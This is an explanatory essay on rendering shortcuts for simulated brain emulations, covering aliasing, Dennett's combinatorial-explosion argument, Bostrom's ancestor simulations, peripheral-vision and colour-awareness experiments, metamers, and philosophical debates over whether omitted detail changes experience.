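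An input-preserving version would have to get every ganglion cell's signal right. If one light value per cell were enough, this would still take only about 1/24 as many values as the uniformly sharp picture. That estimate is optimistic because many of these cells compare the light in different parts of the area they cover.

### Why one ray per receptor is not enough

If Egan's software traced only one ray from each of Paul's rods and cones, it would find the colour of one point per receptor. But a receptor collects light from a small area, so sampling only one point can produce patterns that aren't in the scene.

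Suppose a person looks at a distant fence whose dark and light stripes repeat every 0.9 arcminutes, and her receptors are 1 arcminute apart. Each receptor should pick up a mixture of dark and light, so the fence should look grey. But if the simulator traces only one ray from each receptor, each ray hits either a dark stripe or a light one, and lands a ninth of a cycle further along the pattern than the one before it. This effect, which engineers call aliasing, produces false stripes that repeat every nine receptors and are ten times as wide as the real ones.

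The false stripes also crawl and flicker when she moves her head. Jabbireddy and colleagues note that people remain sensitive to flicker across the whole visual field. She might therefore notice it at the edge of her vision, even though she couldn't have made out the fence there.

The computer can fix this by averaging the light over the area. It could send several rays to random points within the area, which turns the false stripes into random speckle. If the area is half black and half white, one random ray is typically off by half the difference between them, and the average of a hundred rays by 5% of it. The computer could also blur a copy of the fence in advance and look up the average. That works for a flat fence but less well for rippling water, because smoothing the ripples removes the glints instead of averaging them.

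This means the sampling calculation can overstate the saving. At 50° from the centre, each sample covers 676 times the area of a sample in the middle. The computer saves work only if it can find the average for that area without first computing all the detail in it.

### What is out of sight

A simulator can save even more on things the person can't see. In *Virtual Appearances, Virtual Realities*, the novelist Peter Watts notes that a video game doesn't draw the landscape behind the player, but keeps the data ready in case the player turns round. A hidden object can still affect the light in a room, however, as Paul's poster does.

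A painting behind a simulated person might supply 2% of the light on the wall in front of her. If the computer replaces it with a plain rectangle whose average reflectance is 10% wrong, the light on the wall is wrong by 10% of 2%, or 0.2%. Under the best laboratory conditions, people can see contrasts as small as a few tenths of one percent, so this error is at or below the limit. If the whole wall is off by the same amount, the error also creates no visible edge. But a painting that is red on one side and blue on the other could tint the two ends of the wall differently, and a rectangle of one average colour would lose that difference.

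The computer may have to keep lighting errors as small at the edge of her vision as in the middle. *Cortical magnification eliminates differences in contrast sensitivity* compared patterns at 2° and 6° from the centre. When the researchers enlarged the outer patterns to allow for the smaller amount of brain tissue that serves that position, the difference in contrast sensitivity disappeared. The range tested is small, but the result suggests that vision can be less sharp away from the centre without being less sensitive to large patches of light and shade.

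An error that nobody can see may still fail to be input-preserving. The 0.2% error is probably well within the noise of any single cell, but if all the cells share it, it remains when their signals are averaged and their independent noise mostly cancels. If each of 10,000 cells has independent random noise of 5%, their average has noise of only 0.05%, which is smaller than the error. A simulator would therefore have to check the signals both individually and as a group.

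Sound travels around corners more easily than light does, so a computer simulating a clock in the next room can leave out the gears but not the ticking. The ticking has to get louder when somebody opens the door.

Things also keep changing while nobody is looking. In his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers gives the example of a bowl of ice that melts over a day or so. If nobody watches, the computer may only need to work out the temperature of the water at the end. It needs a more detailed model of melting if somebody watches, and a far more detailed one if a camera records the ice for scientists to analyse later.

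Chalmers thinks simplifying a hurricane would be risky because a hurricane leaves traces on many other things. A simplified one would leave slightly different traces, and somebody who analysed them later might be able to detect the simplification. The bowl is safer to simplify because nearly everything that happened in it leaves no trace except in the water's temperature.

### Dennett's combinatorial explosion

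One old argument is that no simulator could keep this up. *Consciousness Explained* (Dennett, 1991) begins with a story in which scientists remove a sleeping person's brain, keep it alive in a vat, and feed it signals so that she believes she is going about her normal life. Philosophers usually grant that this is possible in principle. Dennett replies that a stainless-steel ladder to the moon is also possible in principle, though nobody could build one in practice.

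Dennett thinks the simulation becomes difficult when the person can explore. The scientists might fairly easily make her feel that she was lying on a beach by playing her a recording of warmth and waves. But if she can run her fingers through the sand, they have to supply the right sensation for whatever her fingers do, and each movement leads to many possible next ones. Dennett calls this rapid growth in the number of cases a combinatorial explosion. In *Dennett's Consciousness Explained Prelude*, an online discussion of the chapter, one participant takes him to mean that the operator would have to anticipate every possible observation, and that nothing simpler than the universe could do this.

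A simulator can wait until she moves and then calculate what that movement would feel like. If she can choose among ten movements every second, this takes 60 calculations for a minute. Nobody could prepare a response to every possible minute in advance, because there are $10^{60}$ of them. The explosion therefore rules out a library of recordings, like the city outside Paul's apartment, but it is much less of a problem for a computer that works out the sand from rules.

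Dennett's scientists would still have to do these calculations fast enough for a living brain. A simulator that can pause the brain model doesn't have this problem, but it still needs rules that give the right answer for whatever the person tries. Chalmers similarly concedes that only a fully detailed model could handle every possible observation of a system. He adds that people observe most systems much less closely than would require full detail.

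Both philosophers also notice that it helps to control what people look at. Dennett compares hallucination to a card trick in which the victim seems to choose freely but can only turn over one card. He is sceptical of reports of hallucinations that hold up however the person investigates them. A simulator could likewise compute less by putting someone on an island with no laboratories, though she might reasonably feel that this limited her life.

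### Keeping the story straight

Dennett describes a party game that shows how detail can appear on demand. One player leaves the room, believing that someone will tell the others a dream and that he must then reconstruct it by asking yes-or-no questions. There is no dream, and the others answer "yes" if the last letter of the question is in the first half of the alphabet and "no" otherwise, except that they must never contradict an earlier answer. The player ends up with a detailed story that nobody made up beforehand.

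The game works because of the exception, and a simulator would need a similar one. If the player asks "Did the dreamer ride a horse?" and gets a yes, and then asks "Were there any animals in it?", the last-letter rule gives a no, but the answer has to be yes. Similarly, if a simulated person has seen a blue cup with a chipped handle in a cupboard, the same cup has to be there when she opens the cupboard again.

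The computer could store every detail it had ever shown her, or generate the cup with a fixed procedure that always gave the same result. Storing only what she remembered, which the computer could read from her brain model, may not be enough. She may remember more when she sees the cup again, or find an old photograph of it, and other people may have seen it too.

Instruments make it harder to keep a simulated world consistent. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2001) considers a civilisation that simulates its ancestors and doesn't want them to find out. He argues that the computer could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and keep only a highly compressed version of distant stars. If someone was about to use an electron microscope, the computer could detect this from her brain state and fill in the detail in time. The detail would have to look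 plausible, but she usually couldn't check it against parts of the microscopic world that nobody had examined.

Bostrom allows an exception for systems that people build to get checkable results from microscopic events, such as computers, his main example. If the inhabitants run a long calculation and later verify the answer, it has to be correct. The simulation might therefore have to track every logic element in their computers, though he thinks this would be a small burden for such an advanced civilisation.

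If something went wrong anyway, Bostrom suggests that the simulators could edit the brain of anyone who had noticed, or go back a few seconds and rerun that part differently. Both fixes differ from simplifying the surroundings, because editing someone's brain model changes her mind directly, and rerunning a scene doesn't undo what she felt the first time. Assuming emulated people have experiences at all, someone who was terrified when she saw the road vanish would still have felt a few seconds of terror, even though she wouldn't remember it.

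Most of this effort goes into keeping the inhabitants from finding out that they are simulated. Bostrom requires only that they not notice any irregularities. Someone who already knew she was an emulation could accept a microscope that stopped at a certain magnification and displayed a notice saying so. She would have less to discover, but the simulator wouldn't have to deceive her about what was missing.

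### The cost beside the brain

Bostrom expects brains to take up most of a simulation's computation. He cites one estimate of $10^{14}$ operations per second for a human brain, extrapolated from the work done by a piece of retina, and another of $10^{16}$ to $10^{17}$, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. Modelling the inside of each synapse could take more operations.

The more detailed the brain model has to be, the smaller the share of the total computation that gaze-based rendering can save. Suppose, for illustration, that the computer redraws the view of one eye 100 times per simulated second and spends 100,000 operations on each sample. The uniformly sharp picture would take about $2.8\times10^{14}$ operations per second, and the gaze-based one about $2\times10^{12}$. If the brain model takes $10^{14}$, the sharp picture needs nearly three times as much computation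 as the brain model, and gaze-based rendering reduces this to about 2%. If the brain model takes $10^{16}$, the sharp picture adds less than 3%, so there is little to save.

The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about what a society of emulated people would be like, also expects that surroundings good enough for them to live and work in would need very little computing, since people today are comfortable and fairly productive in video games that need far less computing than emulating a brain would. Surroundings that an emulated person couldn't tell from reality even by careful examination might need many times as much computing as her brain. An employer would pay for more realism only if the improvement in her work was worth more than the realism cost.

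A mansion takes little more computing than a hut if the emulated person living there is only ever in one room. But the mansion might look, sound or smell slightly wrong, and living there could be unpleasant in a way that playing a video game for an evening isn't. A game can leave out smell, taste and most of touch because the player still has the real world, including the chair she sits on and the coffee beside her. An emulated person would have only what the simulator computed, so the success of video games is weak evidence that she would be content.

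Hanson also mentions that the computer might save more by sending lines and areas straight to the neurons that normally receive them, instead of sending points of light to a simulated eye for the visual system to turn into lines and areas. That would skip the retina and perhaps the early stages of vision in the brain. If it replaced any of the brain's own processing, it would be an internal shortcut and not just a way to draw a room with less computation.

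## How much do people experience at the edge of vision?

Gaze-based rendering saves computation because people make out little detail away from where they are looking. But few people would describe their vision as coarse. Someone reading in an armchair doesn't feel that the rest of the room is smeared or colourless. If people do experience a detailed periphery, a simulator that draws a coarse one might remove some of that experience, but if they only believe they do, it may remove nothing.

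*How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026), a review of the field, argues against the idea that people build up the detail by looking around. When someone makes a sandwich, nearly all her glances go to the bread, the knife, the jar and her own hands, and she never looks directly at most of the kitchen. Yet the kitchen seems complete to her almost immediately. People also carry little detail over from one glance to the next. In some experiments on change blindness, researchers delete or rotate an object in a picture while the viewer's eyes are moving. Viewers often miss large changes even when they know to look for them, especially if the object was far from where they were looking or about to look.

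### Why the periphery seems detailed

Beatson and colleagues compare several explanations, and more than one could be true. The simplest is that people overestimate how much they see. In a 2018 experiment by Odegaard and others, people judged the tilt of a striped patch away from the centre of vision, either on its own or between two similar patches. Neighbouring patterns make such judgements harder, an effect called crowding. When people got the tilt wrong, they were more confident if the patch had neighbours. But the experiment didn't compare the edge of vision with the centre.

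In an experiment by Beatson and colleagues, each person saw two striped patches, one where they were looking and one 30° away, with the contrast adjusted so that they could judge the tilt of both equally well. They then said which of their two answers was more likely to be right. People tended to choose the central one, so they were underconfident about the edge. The result reversed when people classified photographs as deserts, beaches, mountains or forests from only the middle of the picture or only the surroundings. With accuracy again equal, they were more confident about what they had seen at the edge. Peripheral vision is good at recognising a type of scene and bad at fine detail, and people's confidence seems to reflect this.

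That is evidence against general overconfidence, but confidence in an answer isn't the same as an impression of detail. Someone could doubt which way stripes at the edge of vision leaned and still feel that she saw stripes. In other experiments, people were more willing to say they had detected something at the edge than at the centre, even when they detected it equally well in both places. So overconfidence may well contribute, though it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

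The brain may also fill in the edge of vision with what is at the centre. In the uniformity illusion, which Otten and others reported in 2017, people stare at the middle of a display whose outer part has a different pattern. After several seconds, many report that the whole display matches the middle. Otten's group later changed the middle to match the outer part once the illusion had set in, so that the display was uniform. Many people went on seeing the outer part as it had appeared during the illusion, which suggests that they had not merely stopped paying attention to it.

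The brain does not always fill in the edge of vision from the centre. Toscani and others found that people judged the far side of an object to be darker when they were looking at a dark part of it than when they were looking at a bright part, but the effect disappeared when they looked at something outside the object. When people look at a honeycomb pattern with small barbs on every cell, they see the barbs only near the point where they are looking.

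Memory is another possible source. When people adjust the colour of a pictured banana until it looks grey, they usually make it slightly blue, apparently because they remember bananas as yellow and have to cancel that out. Metzger, Valsecchi and Toscani found in 2026 that this effect was stronger 10° from the centre of vision than at the centre, as expected if the brain relied more on memory where its colour signals were poor. But memory can only supply typical colours, so it could make a grey banana look yellow to an emulated person but couldn't reveal whether a stranger's coat was red or green.

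The brain also learns how things at the edge of vision will look when the eyes reach them. Valsecchi and Gegenfurtner changed the size of a disc by 10% each time people moved their eyes towards it. People didn't notice, but within a single session the disc's apparent size at the edge of vision shifted to match. If a simulator always drew distant objects slightly too small at the edge of vision and corrected them as the eyes arrived, the person's brain model might gradually adapt and change how large those objects looked, even though she never noticed an error.

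Finally, the brain may keep a summary of each part of the periphery instead of a picture. For a gravel path, it might record the average size, colour and contrast of the stones but not where each one lies. Each summary would cover a larger area further from the centre of vision. Someone could then see correctly that there was gravel everywhere without seeing any particular stone.

Beatson and colleagues suggest combining these ideas. When someone attends to an object at the edge of vision, her brain may fill in its appearance from central vision and memory. The rest of the periphery may stay coarse, and a bias in her judgement may keep her from realising this. They say it is still unknown whether the brain fills in the periphery all the time or only when something there becomes relevant.

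### Removing the colour

Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, ran an experiment that comes close to simplifying a simulation without the person noticing. They had 160 people explore filmed scenes in virtual-reality headsets, such as a symphony rehearsal or a street dance performance, with no other task. The first four scenes lasted 20 seconds each and were unaltered. The fifth, the critical scene, stayed in full colour for seven seconds. Over the next five seconds, the computer gradually removed the colour from everything except a region around the person's gaze, and for the last eight seconds the periphery stayed grey wherever the person looked.

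The 160 people were in four groups of 40, with a different size of coloured region for each group. The headset's view was about 90° wide and 100° high, so for someone looking straight ahead the regions covered roughly these shares of it:

| Radius of coloured region | Share of the view | People who did not notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 3% | 30% |
| 17.5° | 11% | 50% |
| 25° | 22% | 65% |
| 32.5° | 37% | 83% |

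Even these shares are generous, because full colour extended only 4° from the centre and faded steadily to grey at the stated radius. The researchers also set a strict standard for counting participants as unaware. Participants had to answer no to four questions, starting with whether anything had seemed strange and ending with whether they had noticed anything different about the colours. After the researchers showed them the effect, they also had to confirm that they hadn't noticed it.

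In a second study, 20 people who already knew about the effect watched for it and pressed a button when they saw it. The computer enlarged the coloured region when they noticed the change and shrank it when they missed it, to find the radius at which they noticed half the time. That radius averaged about 37.5°. The headset's view ended 45° to either side, so only a narrow strip would have been completely grey. But if the colour faded in the same way as before, it was already half gone at about 21°, and people looking for the change still missed it half the time.

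Everyone in the first study could see the grey periphery clearly once the researchers pointed it out, so their eyes and brains could register the difference between the two versions of the scene. Cohen and colleagues think the explanation for their results is attention, which usually stays close to where the eyes are pointing. The retina has fewer colour-sensitive cones away from the centre, but still about 4,000 per square millimetre, and they conclude that its layout doesn't explain the results.

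It is less clear what the people who didn't notice were experiencing. They may never have experienced much colour at the edge of vision, and so had little to lose. They may have experienced it fading without realising it, since the change was gradual and nobody had told them to compare the end of the scene with the beginning. Or they may have noticed and then forgotten within seconds. Cohen and colleagues favour a failure of awareness over forgetting, because earlier experiments designed to separate the two pointed that way, and because it would be surprising to see most of the world lose its colour and immediately forget it. But they acknowledge that their method may be logically unable to distinguish the two, since they could only ask people afterwards.

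In a conference abstract from the same laboratories, *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) examine whether memory makes a difference. They had 12 people study several scenes in virtual reality. Before the final test, six people saw part of a familiar scene and the other six saw a plain grey image. All 12 then turned their heads towards a neighbouring part of the scene, which had colour only in the middle. Two of the six who had seen the familiar view noticed the missing colour, compared with none of the others.

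With six people per group, that is presumably two people against none. If the familiar view made no difference and two of the twelve would have noticed anyway, both would have been in the familiar-view group by chance 23% of the time. The result also doesn't fit the simplest memory explanation. If memory filled in the missing colour, people who remembered the scene should have been less likely to notice it was gone. Zivsak and colleagues suggest instead that memory creates expectations, which make people more aware when something is missing.

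Researchers can also ask people directly how much colour they saw. In *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022) showed people a ring of 24 coloured letters for 0.3 seconds, about 21° from the point where they were looking. A cue told them which quarter of the ring to attend to. They correctly judged whether the colours were varied or similar 74% of the time for that quarter and 66% of the time for the rest of the ring, compared with 50% for guessing. They also rated their impression of the colours from 1 to 4, and their ratings for the unattended letters averaged 1.99. A rating of 2 meant a vague sense that the letters were coloured, without clearly seeing the colours of individual letters.

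So these people took in some colour where they weren't attending, and they described it as vague. In a second experiment, they were also less confident about the unattended letters, which suggests they had a fair idea of how little they had seen. But seeing a brief flash of letters in a laboratory isn't much like looking around a room. People may describe the edge of their vision accurately when a researcher asks about it straight away, and still assume at other times that they see everything in full colour.

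### Images that people can't tell apart

A stricter test is whether people can distinguish two images when they are trying to. Metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart. A pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light are metamers, because they have the same effect on all three kinds of cone. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) explains that later stages of vision can't recover information that an earlier stage has discarded. Two images will therefore look identical if they produce identical responses in every cell that carries signals out of the retina.

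That is the principle behind an input-preserving shortcut, but metamers can also arise at later stages of visual processing. Two images might produce different signals in the optic nerve and still look the same because a later stage discards the difference. If we knew exactly what the later stages discard, a simulation could leave out much more.

In 2011, Freeman and Simoncelli built a model that divides an image into overlapping regions, which get larger further from the centre, and records only summary statistics for each region. They then generated images that had the same statistics as a photograph but were otherwise scrambled. People looking at the centre couldn't tell two such images apart as long as each region was no wider than about half its distance from the centre. At 20° from the centre, for example, a region 10° wide could be scrambled in this way. Cells in V2, the second visual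 area of the cortex, also respond to areas about half as wide as their distance from the centre.

Freeman and Simoncelli had only compared scrambled images with each other, so their result didn't show that ordinary vision outside the centre is a kind of texture, as some people concluded. Two scrambled images can look alike without looking like the original photograph, just as two patches of television static with the same average brightness look alike but don't look like an equally bright forest. Wallis, Funke and colleagues therefore added the original photographs in *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers* (2019). They showed people three images in a row, two of them identical, and asked which was the odd one out.

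People easily distinguished the originals from the scrambled versions when each region was half as wide as its distance from the centre of gaze, a ratio of 0.5. For pictures made up mostly of textures such as grass or gravel, they could no longer tell the difference once the ratio fell to about 0.36. For pictures with faces, buildings or clear edges, the estimated threshold was 0.22, and two of these pictures were still easy to distinguish at 0.25, the smallest ratio the researchers could generate. At 20° from the centre, a ratio of 0.22 means regions 4.4° wide instead of 10°, so a simulator would need about five times as many of them. It would also need smaller regions for a face than for a gravel path beside it.

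Broderick and colleagues tested two simpler models on images about 54° wide. One preserved only the average brightness of each region, while the other also preserved the amount of contrast at several orientations and pattern sizes. The second could use regions about four times as wide before people noticed a difference. As in the earlier study, people were better at telling two images apart when one was the original photograph. For the jacket that looks too smooth in a foveated display, this means that a simulator can place each thread much less precisely if it keeps the right amount of fine contrast at the edge of vision.

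The grey peripheries in Cohen and colleagues' headsets were not metamers of the coloured ones, because people could tell them apart as soon as they tried. A true metamer is a much better candidate for a shortcut that doesn't change experience. However, it only works for a fixed gaze, because the scrambling becomes obvious when someone looks straight at it. The simulator would have to replace it whenever the eyes moved.

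Even so, a test of whether people can tell two images apart measures what they can do, which may not settle what they experience. The uniformity illusion, in which the edge of vision comes to look like the middle, gives a reason for caution. Suárez-Pinilla and others tested the illusion using an aftereffect. After a person stares at lines that lean to one side, upright lines look for a while as if they lean to the other. People who reported that the lines at the edge had come to match those in the middle still had the aftereffect that the real lines would cause. Some part of their visual systems was apparently still responding to the real lines, even though they reported seeing something else.

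*Vision as looking and seeing through a bottleneck* (Zhaoping, 2026) describes an invisible difference that affects where people look. People viewed a display of many similar bars, with one bar shown to the right eye and all the others to the left. They couldn't tell which bar was different, but when it was far enough from the centre, their eyes usually jumped to it first. If a simulator removed this difference because people can't see it, the simulated people would look somewhere else and so see something else.

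### Experiencing more than one can report

People have long disagreed about whether someone can have an experience without being able to report it. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), the philosopher Ned Block argues that people experience more than they can attend to, remember or report. This claim, known as overflow, relies heavily on an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960.

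Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. People said they had seen all or nearly all of the letters, but they could name only about four. He then played a high, middle or low tone just after the letters had vanished to indicate which row to report. Now people could name nearly every letter in that row, whichever row it was. They hadn't known which row he would ask for, so they must still have had information about almost all twelve letters when they heard the tone. Block thinks the natural explanation is that they experienced all the letters, as they said, but that working memory has room for only about four.

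Block's opponents accept the result but explain it differently. They say the extra information was unconscious until the tone directed attention to one row. Before that, people consciously saw a few particular letters and had only a general impression that the rest were letters. This would also explain why people say they saw all the letters.

Bronfman, Jacobson and Usher (2019), in *Impoverished or rich consciousness outside attentional focus*, think a later experiment by Landman and others makes that harder to believe. It used eight rectangles, each either upright or on its side. People could keep track of the orientation of about four rectangles, or six to eight if a cue shown about a second and a half after the rectangles disappeared identified the one that mattered. If the opponents are right, people must at first have seen some of the rectangles without seeing their orientation. Bronfman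 and colleagues doubt that anyone could have such an experience, because blurring a picture of a rectangle until its orientation disappears leaves a round smudge.

The philosopher Ian Phillips replies that this treats experience too much like a photograph. Someone can imagine a striped tiger without imagining a definite number of stripes, so perhaps she can also see a rectangle without seeing it at a definite orientation. Both sides can therefore account for what people report. The experiments used small displays near the centre of vision, so even if Block is right about them, they don't show that people experience much detail 40° from the centre.

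Block recognises that people's reports can't always settle what they experience. He describes a patient, G.K., who could see a face on his left if there was nothing else to look at, but denied seeing it if there was also something on his right. A brain area that responds to faces was almost as active when he denied seeing the face as when he reported it. He may have experienced a face that he couldn't report, or the activity may not have been enough for experience. Asking him again wouldn't show which. Block proposes looking for the theory that best explains all the evidence from psychology and neuroscience together, much as scientists draw conclusions about water in places they could never observe.

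Michael Cohen, who later ran the virtual-reality experiment, and Daniel Dennett replied to this kind of argument in their 2011 article *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*. Bronfman and colleagues summarise their objection: science has no need for a further kind of consciousness to which the person has no access. On this view, unconscious processing already explains the extra information, and calling it an experience adds nothing that anyone could check. Cohen and Dennett would presumably say that G.K. didn't experience the face, because the activity had none of the usual effects of seeing one, such as recognising or remembering it.

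Dennett had already applied this idea to the edge of vision in *Consciousness Explained*. He imagines someone walking into a room whose wallpaper consists of hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. She sees almost at once that they are all Marilyns, but she can have looked directly at only a few of them, and her peripheral vision isn't good enough to distinguish a portrait of Marilyn from a blob of roughly the same shape. Dennett thinks her brain just concludes that the rest are the same, without copying the portraits it has identified across an inner picture of the wall. It doesn't need such a picture, because nobody inside her head is going to look at it. She can get the detail from the wall itself whenever she wants by moving her eyes.

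Zhaoping makes a similar point with a refrigerator. Someone might think its light is always on because it is on every time she opens the door. Similarly, people assume they see the whole world clearly at once because it looks clear wherever they look. If this is right, a simulator could replace the distant Marilyns with blobs without taking away any experience, as long as the blobs still led the brain to the same conclusion and the portraits were there when the simulated person looked at them.

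In a 2017 article, the neuroscientist Andrew Haun and three colleagues argued for richer experience at the edge of vision. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya* contains three replies and their response. Haun and colleagues argue that peripheral colour experience is much like central colour experience, because people can identify colours at the edge if the coloured patches are large enough. The philosopher Nico Orlandi objects that real objects don't grow when they move to the edge of someone's vision. Haun and colleagues answer that natural scenes contain patches of colour of every size, so there are usually plenty of large ones at the edge. *What is visible across the visual field?* (Haun 2021) later supported their view with a model of human contrast and colour sensitivity. When Haun applied the model to photographs of natural scenes, he found no large qualitative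 difference in colourfulness or sharpness between the centre and the periphery.

Phillips points out that one of Haun and colleagues' own sources gives less support to their view. The vision scientist Stuart Anstis wrote that a page of text seems equally sharp all over, but that anyone who keeps looking at the middle and attends carefully to the edge realises that the edge is illegible. Still, someone can see that words are illegible while seeing a good deal of black and white, and Haun and colleagues don't claim that people can read out of the corners of their eyes.

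Critics say that the impression of a colourful periphery is an illusion, because the brain has too little information to support it. Haun and colleagues' most important reply is that an illusory experience is still a real one. Someone who experiences colour where there is none is wrong about the world, but she is still right that she experiences colour. They also cannot imagine what it would be like to see an array of coloured discs as a few actual discs plus some statistics about the others.

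Dennett would deny that the person in the wallpapered room has a colourful, detailed experience at the edge of her vision in addition to her belief that the edge is colourful and detailed. Haun and colleagues think she does have this experience and that her belief reports it. Experiments on what people notice can't easily settle the question, because both views predict that she will say the same thing. Introspection can't easily settle it either, because attending to the edge may change what one experiences there.

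### Which shortcuts remain in doubt

These experiments don't count against shortcuts that preserve the brain's input. Given the same input, the brain will fill in, summarise or ignore the periphery as it did before.

Replacing part of the scene with a metamer is less certain to preserve experience, but the evidence that it does is fairly strong if people have tried to tell the metamer from the original and failed. Someone could still object that the early stages of vision would work differently, and that experience might depend on them. The simulator would also need metamers that work for moving scenes and for the particular person, and Wallis and colleagues' results suggest that these would save less computation than people once hoped.

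Removing colour, or any other detail a person can see when she attends to it, is much more doubtful. Cohen and colleagues showed that most people may go eight seconds without noticing that colour is missing, but an emulated person would have years to notice. She might one day attend to the edge of her vision without moving her eyes, as the people in the second study did, and find that it was grey.

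A simulator could prevent this by following her attention, as Paul's software perhaps does in *Permutation City*, and restoring the colour just before she checked. She would then find colour every time she looked for it, as people find the refrigerator light on every time they open the door. On Dennett's view she would have lost nothing, because having a colourful periphery was never more than finding colour whenever she looked. If Haun and colleagues are right, she might experience less colour than before for most of her life and would still sincerely report that nothing had changed.

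## Why might leaving out detail change the experience?

Even someone who accepts that a fully detailed emulation would be conscious may distrust a simulation that draws things only when the emulated person looks at them. Her worry might run like this:

1. A person's ordinary experience includes the edge of her visual field.
2. The simulation doesn't compute the detail there.
3. What an emulated person experiences depends on what the simulation computes.
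4. Therefore her experience differs from the one she would have had in an ordinary room.

### Two meanings of "detail"

Suppose a bookcase stands 40° to one side of where an emulated woman is looking. "The detail there" could mean the lettering on the books or her perception of them, which includes the signals from her retinas and everything her brain model does with those signals. In an ordinary room, her eyes couldn't resolve the lettering at that angle. If the computer replaces it with bands of colour that produce the same retinal signals, it leaves out the lettering but still computes her perception in full.

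The argument therefore shifts from a claim about her perception in ordinary experience to a claim about the books, because a shortcut that preserves the input she receives removes detail only from the books.

This can be made more exact. Let $W(t)$ be the state of everything outside her brain model, $x(t)$ the state of the brain model, and $s(W(t))$ the signals that reach it, so that

$$x(t+1)=F\big(s(W(t)),\,x(t)\big).$$

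A perfect input-preserving shortcut replaces $W$ with something simpler that sends the brain model the same signals $W$ would have sent, whatever she does. If the brain model starts in the same state and receives the same signals, its next state is the same. It then sends the same commands to her eyes, hands and heart, and so receives the same signals again. This repeats at every step, so the brain model goes through exactly the same states with the shortcut as without it. If her experience depends only on those states, the shortcut can't change it.

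Real shortcuts reproduce the brain's activity only to within its normal noise, and small differences can grow. An hour later, she might be thinking about lunch instead of the books. But noise in her own brain could have had the same effect, so this is no reason to think she would experience less.

This reasoning doesn't apply to removing the colour from the edge of her vision, because that changes the signals. The dispute about overflow therefore still matters in that case.

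The argument applies to shortcuts that preserve the brain model's inputs only if experience depends on more than the model's states. It might also depend on the objects around the emulated person, on her body, or on the machine that runs the program.

### If the object is part of the experience

Relational views of perception, such as naive realism, hold that seeing a lemon is a relation between a person and a lemon, like standing next to one. The lemon is part of the experience, not just its cause. Someone hallucinating a lemon would have a different kind of experience, even if she couldn't tell the difference. So two people whose brains were in the same state could have different experiences because different things were in front of them.

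Relationalists could disagree about what an emulated person sees. In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, which exist as patterns of activity in a computer and can affect other things. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), a talk about the book, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes Chalmers's slogan that "virtual reality is genuine reality". Chalmers is claiming that tables and chairs exist in a simulation, not that they are parts of anyone's experience. But a relationalist could borrow his account and say that the emulated person sees a digital bookcase. A relationalist who rejected it might regard the whole simulated room as a kind of hallucination, however detailed it was.

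On the borrowed account, the shortcut makes a difference because a digital bookcase with bands of colour is a different object from one with titles. But people never see every part of an object. Someone looking at a house from the street doesn't see the kitchen, and a film set without a kitchen could present the same visible front. The lettering at 40° is like the kitchen, since the viewer couldn't have seen it anyway, so perhaps leaving it out changes the object without changing anything that was visible to her.

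A more drastic shortcut would be to replace the bookcase with a formula that produced the right signals. Her brain model would go through the same states, but she would arguably no longer be seeing anything. A relationalist should therefore care more about whether the digital bookcase exists than about how detailed it is.

### Knowing how to look

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë also think that seeing involves the world, but their view is much more favorable to rendering on demand. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), they argue that seeing is a skilled way of exploring one's surroundings that relies on practical knowledge of how the signals from the eyes change as one moves. They compare it to holding a bottle with one's eyes closed. The fingers touch only a few places, but the person feels that she is holding a whole bottle because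 she knows what she would feel if she moved her hand.

On this view, the edge of vision seems detailed because a person knows she could look there and find the detail. As in Dennett's wallpaper example, she doesn't need a detailed picture in her head, and an emulated person wouldn't need one in the computer. If the emulated person looks at the bookcase and finds the titles there, she gets what an ordinary room would have given her.

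Besides keeping the titles consistent and showing them in time, the simulator would have to let sudden events at the edge of her vision attract her attention. It could leave out the grain of a shelf, for example, but not a cup falling off it. The street in *Permutation City* fails this standard badly because Paul's movements don't have their usual effects.

Colour is a more complicated case. When someone looks away from a red coat, the signals from the coat change in a way that her brain has learned. If the simulator removes all colour more than 25° from the centre of her gaze, the signals change in an unfamiliar way. But if her brain model learned the new pattern, the coat might look red at the edge of her vision again, even though no colour signals were arriving from there. The sensorimotor view might therefore allow some shortcuts that are not input-preserving.

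Ned Block objects that knowing how to move may help to cause an experience without being what the experience consists of. Dreams seem to support him, since a dreamer can see a vivid scene without exploring real surroundings. But if Block is right and the experience depends only on the brain, that doesn't support the claim that simplifying the simulation changes experience either, because a shortcut that preserves the brain model's inputs leaves its states unchanged.

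### A faked heartbeat

The body is more likely to be involved in experience than an object such as a bookcase. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

Part of Seth's case comes from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects those predictions when they are wrong. Seth thinks that what people consciously perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of those signals. The guess is mostly about what is there when the signals come from a bookcase, but more about keeping the body in a safe state when they come from the heart or gut. For example, blood pressure rises briefly when someone stands up, which keeps them from fainting. Seth suggests that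 this difference explains why emotions feel good or bad, whereas visual experience is mainly of objects in space.

Suppose a simulator saved computation by feeding an emulated person a recording of a steady heartbeat. When something frightened her, her brain model would send signals to speed up her heart, but the signals coming back would still be those of a steady heartbeat. She might lose the feeling of her heart pounding, and perhaps some of the fear. If the simulator introduced this shortcut gradually, she might not notice, since, as Seth remarks in another context, a person's experience can change without her experiencing the change.

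A simple heart model that sped up at the right moments could avoid the problem without simulating any heart cells. It would have to respond correctly all day to signals that the emulated person's brain sent without her awareness. The simulator could save computation on a wall whenever she looked away from it, but it would have fewer such opportunities with her heart because her brain and heart constantly exchange signals.

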